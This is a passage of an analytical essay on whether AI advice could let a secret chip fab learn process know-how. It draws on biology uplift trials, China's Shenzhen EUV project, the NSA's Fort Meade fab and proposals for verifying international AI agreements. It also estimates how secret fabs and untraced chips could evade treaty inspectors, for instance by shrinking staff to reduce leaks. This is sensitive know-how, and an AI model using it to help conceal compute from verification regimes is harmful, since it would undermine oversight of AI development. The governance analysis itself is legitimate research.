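Several features of a fab should make AI advice more useful there than it was to Hong's novices, most obviously that machines do the handling. So many of the novices failed the opening test of measuring small volumes of liquid that the researchers added an easier standard on the second day. In a fab, the machine controls the dose, temperature and time, and engineers can copy a working recipe as a file to another machine of the same type. A model therefore has much less to convey about manual technique.

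A model can also get more information in a fab. The biology participants had to describe their problems in words or send photographs, and 40% of the AI group never sent a photograph. A model with access to a fab's machine logs and measurements would not depend on a beginner to notice and describe what matters.

Automated biology laboratories show how this could work. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo Bioworks' robotic laboratory. The model designed experiments on the mixture used to make a protein, and robots carried them out. After six rounds and more than 36,000 experiments over six months, the protein cost $422 per gram to make, down from the previous best of $698.

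People chose the problem and set the limits on the model's experiments. The largest gain came in the third round, when the team gave the model internet access and data analysis tools. The team also improved two of the biological ingredients in that round, so the model's share of the gain is unknown. A bigger obstacle to copying this approach in a secret fab is the small number of experiments the fab could run. If it started 100 wafers a month, it would process about 600 in six months. Test circuits would help only partly, because most recipe changes apply to a whole wafer at once.

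Bad advice would also waste more time in a fab, because feedback is slower. Participants in the biology trial could get their DNA checked within a day and try again as often as they liked, but most still ran out of time. In a fab, a check that needs the full process flow can take months.

The participants also worked alone, on separate tasks, with standard materials that thousands of people have described online. Hong and colleagues warn that their results don't show whether novices could set up a working laboratory or complete a whole project, because the trial supplied the equipment and did not ask anyone to join the tasks together. In a fab, joining the steps together is the hardest part. If newcomers with only the internet found a good recipe for half of 200 steps, and AI raised this share 1.4-fold, to 70%, the number of bad steps would fall from 100 to 60. That would save a lot of work,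 but the fab would still produce no working chips until its engineers had fixed the remaining 60.

Some of a fab's know-how concerns particular machines, such as how one etching chamber behaves in the week after a cleaning. A model can't have read about this, but it could work some of it out from the machine's data, as the agent in the X-ray mirror experiment did with its deposition rates. Other know-how is shared among a team. A model could keep better notes than a shift supervisor and make them available to everyone, but none of the trials tested groups, so they don't show whether such notes would give newcomers a veteran team's shared judgement.

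Maintenance is the part of fab work that most resembles the biology trial, since technicians still do much of it by hand. Video was the novices' favourite resource, but videos of someone servicing a particular etching machine are presumably much rarer than videos of someone growing cells. Glasses that correct the wearer could help if a model had learned from recordings of skilled technicians, but a secret fab would first have to get those recordings.

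### Help for novices and help for trained engineers

A secret fab would probably employ a few experienced engineers and many people with little experience, so AI's effect on experts matters as much as its effect on novices. Hong and colleagues expect the two effects to differ. An expert can ask precise questions, recognise wrong answers and apply good ones to work already under way, while a novice may be unable to do any of these. But an expert already knows much of the information a model could provide.

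Written exercises weakly suggest that AI helps experts more than students. In 2024 OpenAI had 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answer questions about planning a biological threat, some with GPT-4 and some without. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, though neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic reported a clearer gain in 2026, when biologists with doctorates scored 64% on a similar exercise using one of its newest models, compared with 37% for those who had only the internet. Neither company asked participants to carry out a plan in a laboratory.

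Trained researchers also seem to get less from AI in the lab than at a desk. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps less with laboratory work. This may be partly because so much of that work is manual. If so, engineers in an automated fab could gain more from AI than biologists do.

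The hints in Reilly and colleagues' test suggest how a mixed team might work. If one sentence from a person who knows the field can put a model on the right track, a single experienced engineer could direct many more experiments while the model handles the details and answers beginners' routine questions. The etching game at Lam Research also went best when an engineer started and an algorithm finished. In both cases the experienced person's contribution was small, but the algorithms and agents did much worse without it.

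AI advice would change the hiring problem more than remove it. A fab that once needed a dozen specialists might manage with three or four, and a team like the 2,000 engineers who ran experiments for Liang Mong-song at SMIC might shrink to a few hundred. These reductions are guesses, since nobody has measured how far AI lets a small expert team replace a large one on a process of several hundred steps. The fab would also depend more on each remaining expert. If one left or was wrong about something, their colleagues would be poorly placed to notice that the model's advice had started to go wrong.

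## Whether a fab can learn while staying secret

A secret fab with a few experts and good AI advice would still have to learn without attracting attention. Fabs usually gain know-how by recruiting experienced people, calling in engineers from their equipment suppliers, picking up solutions from other fabs, and running large numbers of wafers on purchased materials, all of which involve outsiders. A secret fab would risk exposure if it did all this but would learn slowly if it did none of it. AI advice could ease this conflict if it replaced what outsiders provide.

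### What each source of know-how gives away

Recruiting leaves traces because few people have the experience a new fab needs most, and employers tend to notice when they leave. Former employees of Samsung and TSMC ended up in court, although by then the know-how had often been in use for years. Barnett (2026) argues similarly in *The Closing Window* that so few people can advance the most capable AI systems that a government would struggle to recruit the best of them into a secret programme unnoticed. He adds that restrictions on researchers would be far less effective if AI could do the research itself. Similarly, if AI advice let a fab manage with four specialists instead of a dozen, employers would have fewer departures to notice.

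AI advice might protect a secret fab mainly by reducing the number of people who know about it. Suppose each of them has the same small chance p of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that N people keep the secret for T years is then

(1 − p)^(N·T)

If each person independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret each year, the chance of keeping it for five years is about 0.005% for 2,000 people, 22% for 300 and 94% for 12. The 0.1% is only an illustration. In a real project, many staff would know only part of the story, and outsiders would have other evidence besides leaks. Still, staff numbers affect the result so strongly in this calculation that a tool that shrank the team could help secrecy even if it added nothing to the fab's process knowledge.

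Equipment makers know where they installed their machines, and their engineers see the building whenever they come to repair one. A language model can do some of the engineers' work, such as interpreting logs and manuals. It can't supply or install replacement parts, and much of the information it would need is in the makers' own service records.

Secrecy mostly cuts a fab off from what other fabs know, and a language model can replace only the part they have published. Secrecy can also divide the people inside the fab. Process integration depends on lithography, etching and deposition engineers comparing results, which is harder if each is allowed to know only about their own step. A model that read every team's records might find faults that no single team would see. Nobody seems to have published a test of this, and somebody would still have to understand the whole process well enough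 to judge the model's answer.

Of the things a fab needs in order to learn, AI advice is least able to replace wafers. By Bohn's figures, a fab starting 100 wafers a month could hardly ever confirm a 1% improvement in yield. At 1,000 wafers a month, confirming it would take between one and 16 months. But the larger fab would also buy about ten times as much silicon, gas and chemicals, and inspectors can ask suppliers about their sales. AI could choose better experiments, but the fab would still need wafers to check the results.

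### The lithography project in Shenzhen

A Chinese project to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine is the best recent example of people trying to acquire chip know-how in secret. EUV light prints the smallest features on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and it says it has never sold one to a customer in China.

According to Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in a high-security Shenzhen laboratory completed a prototype EUV machine in early 2025 that fills nearly an entire factory floor. By December it was producing EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wants working chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Meeting either date would be much faster than ASML's progress from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in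 2019, but the Chinese team knows that the technology works and can study ASML's machines.

The project had the resources of a large state programme. The telecoms company Huawei coordinates a network of companies and research institutes with thousands of engineers. In 2019 China began a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000). The Shenzhen team included recently retired ASML engineers born in China, some of whom worked under false names. Reuters' sources said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers.

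The project also had about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from lithography machines. A camera films each desk to document the work, and staff earn a bonus when they reassemble a part successfully. This looks like an attempt to record manual skills so that other people can study them. A model would need films like these to coach technicians, though Reuters doesn't report any use of AI.

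The project has recruited experienced people with know-how about the machine, but its prototype still lags behind ASML's machines, largely because the team has struggled to obtain optics as good as those of the German company Carl Zeiss. Hardly anyone can make such optics, and Zeiss's mirrors take months to produce.

Almost every source of know-how left a trace that outsiders could see:

- ASML employees in the Netherlands said Huawei's recruiters had approached them since at least 2020.
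- Dutch intelligence warned in April 2025 that China was recruiting Western scientists and staff of high-tech companies.
- One of the research institutes advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website.
- A team led by ASML's former head of light source technology filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

These traces showed that China was trying to build such a machine, which was already known, but they did not show how far it had got. In April 2025, when the prototype already existed, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right, since the prototype has made no chips. The public learned of the prototype in December because several people who knew about the project spoke to Reuters anonymously. The Chinese government and Huawei did not respond to questions, so the account depends on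 those people. Intelligence agencies may have known earlier. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) reports one China watcher's suggestion that the case was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

The project weakens the idea that secrecy makes learning impossible. A team worked for years, apparently with strict limits on what staff could say, and built a machine sooner than analysts expected. But the team worked in a country whose government protected it and where no inspector had a right to visit, and it built only one of the many kinds of machine a fab needs. There is also a selection effect, because the evidence can't include projects that nobody has exposed.

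### The NSA's plant at Fort Meade

The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-making for the United States, once ran its own fab, the Special Processing Laboratory, at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. The lab made classified chips for specific tasks. According to *Microelectronics Chip Manufacturing* (1995), a Department of Defense Inspector General audit released in 2024, the commercial firms that could make such chips did not want to accept the agency's security rules and delivery schedules.

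The NSA identified the need for the plant in fiscal year 1983, began construction in 1986 and finished in 1990. Building and equipping it cost about $125 million. National Semiconductor, an American chip maker, supplied the equipment and manufacturing technology, and the plant ran three of the company's processes on six-inch wafers. Sources differ on who ran the plant. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported that National Semiconductor operated it until the NSA took control in January 1991. *NSA seeking new business for in-house CMOS wafer fab* (Rhea, a trade-press article from the late 1990s) and *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (Blessing, 2025) both describe the company as running it. The Inspector General's audit mentions an operational support contract, so company staff may have kept working there under the NSA's control.

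By the time Rhea wrote, the plant was starting about 1,000 wafers a month, with about 150 designs in production and features of 1,000, 800 and 500 nm. The NSA's marketing director for microelectronics said yields were around 15% for large dies and 80 to 90% for small ones, comparable to the industry average. He was giving a sales pitch, but the figures are at least consistent with each other. By the Poisson formula, a 15% yield means about 1.9 defects per die and an 85% yield about 0.16, so the same defect density would explain both if the large dies had about twelve times the area of the small ones.

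NSA's fab is the best evidence that a government can run a small, secure fab at normal yields. It is weaker evidence about a secret fab because only the chips were secret. The agency justified the building to Congress, a commercial firm equipped it, and auditors visited. The know-how came from industry, and NSA's *Technology Transfer* page describes the agency's reliance on industrial chip technology.

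Secrecy conflicted with volume even here. The auditors found that the plant was underused because managers had not considered making unclassified chips there. The NSA exhibited at technical conferences from 1993 and later looked for customers in other government agencies. Output rose from about 3,000 dies when the plant opened to 450,000, apparently per year. Some of that increase came from demand, so it doesn't measure how quickly the staff learned.

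The plant lost its role because upgrading it to meet new requirements cost too much. The Department of Defense's *OSD RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2006) estimated that the initial upgrade to meet the NSA's next requirements would cost $1.7 billion, more than ten times what the plant had cost to build, and said the agency could not afford it. The NSA turned to IBM under a contract of up to ten years. The Pentagon expected to spend $22 million to $45 million a year on the arrangement, with a similar contribution from the NSA. The agency's director had ordered the plant to keep operating through at least fiscal year 2006, and no public source seems to give the date it closed.

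According to Blessing, IBM sold its fabs to GlobalFoundries, which stopped developing more advanced nodes in 2018. The Pentagon's arrangement for buying from industry could then no longer guarantee it the most advanced chips, and in 2024 the Pentagon awarded Intel $3 billion for a secure production programme. The US government had a large budget, willing suppliers and no need to hide its fabs, yet it could not keep a dedicated fab of its own near the leading edge. A lack of know-how may have contributed, but the documents mention only money and equipment.

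Smaller plants were possible at older nodes. From 1988, the Pentagon's research agency and the Air Force paid Texas Instruments to develop flexible, low-volume chip production. They projected that such a plant would cost about $30 million, against $175 million for the cheapest conventional one, and could make 50,000 chips a year. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the work succeeded technically, but no defence organisation planned to buy a plant because none needed enough chips. GAO's *Defense Microelectronics* describes a defence facility that acquires process lines commercial firms are abandoning and uses reverse engineering and prototyping to keep supplying the chips. This supports the view that an experienced team can recover an old process after its owners have abandoned it.

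### What designers of AI agreements assume

Researchers who design international agreements on AI mostly treat secret fabs as a minor threat. Their reasons have more to do with equipment, suppliers and size than with know-how.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) says secret production at undeclared fabs is theoretically possible. It recommends that governments use satellites and other national means to look for signs of construction, and that they monitor the sales of companies that supply fabs. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds on-site inspections and continuous monitoring of chip plants, with a precedent in the START I nuclear arms treaty. Inspectors could check whether a declared plant was building the agreed control mechanisms into its chips.

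Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that building a chip supply chain covertly appears very difficult. Their judgement covers the whole chain, including the makers of machines and materials, which is much harder to build than a single fab supplied from outside. They also recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews, which could reveal secret chip production regardless of how much know-how its operators have.

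Barnett considers whether someone might invent a way to make AI chips without today's huge fabs. He thinks this is unlikely soon, because chip manufacturing is among the most complex industrial processes and new processes have historically taken decades to mature. Of these arguments, his is the closest to the view that tacit knowledge is a barrier to secret fabs, but it concerns a new method, and a secret fab could use an existing one.

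The most explicit assessment is in Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). They say covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because the required size and complexity make them infeasible to build, and they expect this to hold in the coming years. They don't say how much of the complexity comes from know-how, and their supporting facts are about suppliers. Only ASML makes EUV machines, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and TSMC makes almost all advanced processors.

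| Work | Reasons involving equipment, suppliers or size | Reasons involving know-how |
|---|---|---|
| *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* | Construction and supplier sales are observable | None |
| Scher and Thiergart | The supply chain is narrow and easier to monitor | None stated separately |
| Barnett | Few fabs and few suppliers | New processes take decades to mature |
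| Koopmanschap and Barten | Size of fabs, few suppliers | Possibly part of "complexity" |

The agreement between these assessments is weaker evidence than it seems because they are not independent. Both Barnett and Koopmanschap and Barten build on a treaty proposal that Scher and others published in 2025. None of them presents a study of how small or hidden a working fab could be.

The focus on suppliers also overlooks engineers' know-how. A monopoly on EUV machines doesn't stop others from making AI processors, since SMIC makes Huawei's with older lithography machines and thousands of engineers. Know-how is a larger part of the obstacle to making chips this way. Yet in the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, none of the 11 types of measure for preventing uncontrolled acquisition of chips concerns chip engineers. Blessing notes that the American export controls of October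 2022 do cover expertise in making chips below 14 nm, as well as the chips themselves.

### When less computing is enough

The assessment that covert fabs are infeasible applies to the chips that matter most today. Agreements typically set an amount of computing above which inspectors must monitor the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this threshold to fall as AI developers find ways to train dangerous systems with less computing. They think a covert fab would then become feasible because it could be simpler and smaller.

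Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability shrinks by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A system that takes 10,000 H100s to train would take 100 after a little over four years at the slowest rate, or a little over one year at the fastest. At a 4% yield, the small fab would need over three years to make 10,000 such processors, but less than two weeks to make 100.

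That comparison assumes a fab that can make H100s. An older process would yield far less computing. The Fort Meade plant reported 450,000 dies. If each had held as many transistors as Intel's 486, all of them together would have had about as many transistors as seven H100s, and those transistors would have been much slower. Even if the threshold fell a lot, a plant like that one would remain irrelevant to AI for some time.

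If the threshold fell, the know-how and equipment barriers would probably both weaken, because a fab could use an older node, where both are lower. Reuters found auctions in China selling older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. Monitoring sales of the newest machines would do little to detect a fab that didn't need them, so Koopmanschap and Barten suggest tracking chip-making equipment as well as chips.

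They still expect hidden computing to evade inspectors before hidden fabs do. A data centre with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container, while the clean room at Fort Meade covered 20,000 square feet (about 1,900 square metres) for a 1990s process. Using existing chips is also quicker than building a new fab. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios, sets out a plan for the United States and China to delay superintelligence. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the plan would put auditors and inspectors in chip factories, and its supplement on covert projects estimates that governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips.

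If 1.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide remained untraced, that would be about 300,000 chips. A fab starting 100 wafers a month would need almost a century to make that many at a 4% yield, and about 15 years at 25%. Untraced chips would therefore be a much larger source of hidden computing than a small secret fab for at least the first several years of an agreement.

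Untraced chips wear out, however, and a long agreement gives a secret fab time to learn. CXMT, which hired and bought openly, took seven years to reach the process that prosecutors say it copied. An agreement that lasted until 2040 would give a secret fab enough time to do the same at half the speed. The know-how barrier would then protect the agreement only if inspectors noticed the fab while it was still learning.
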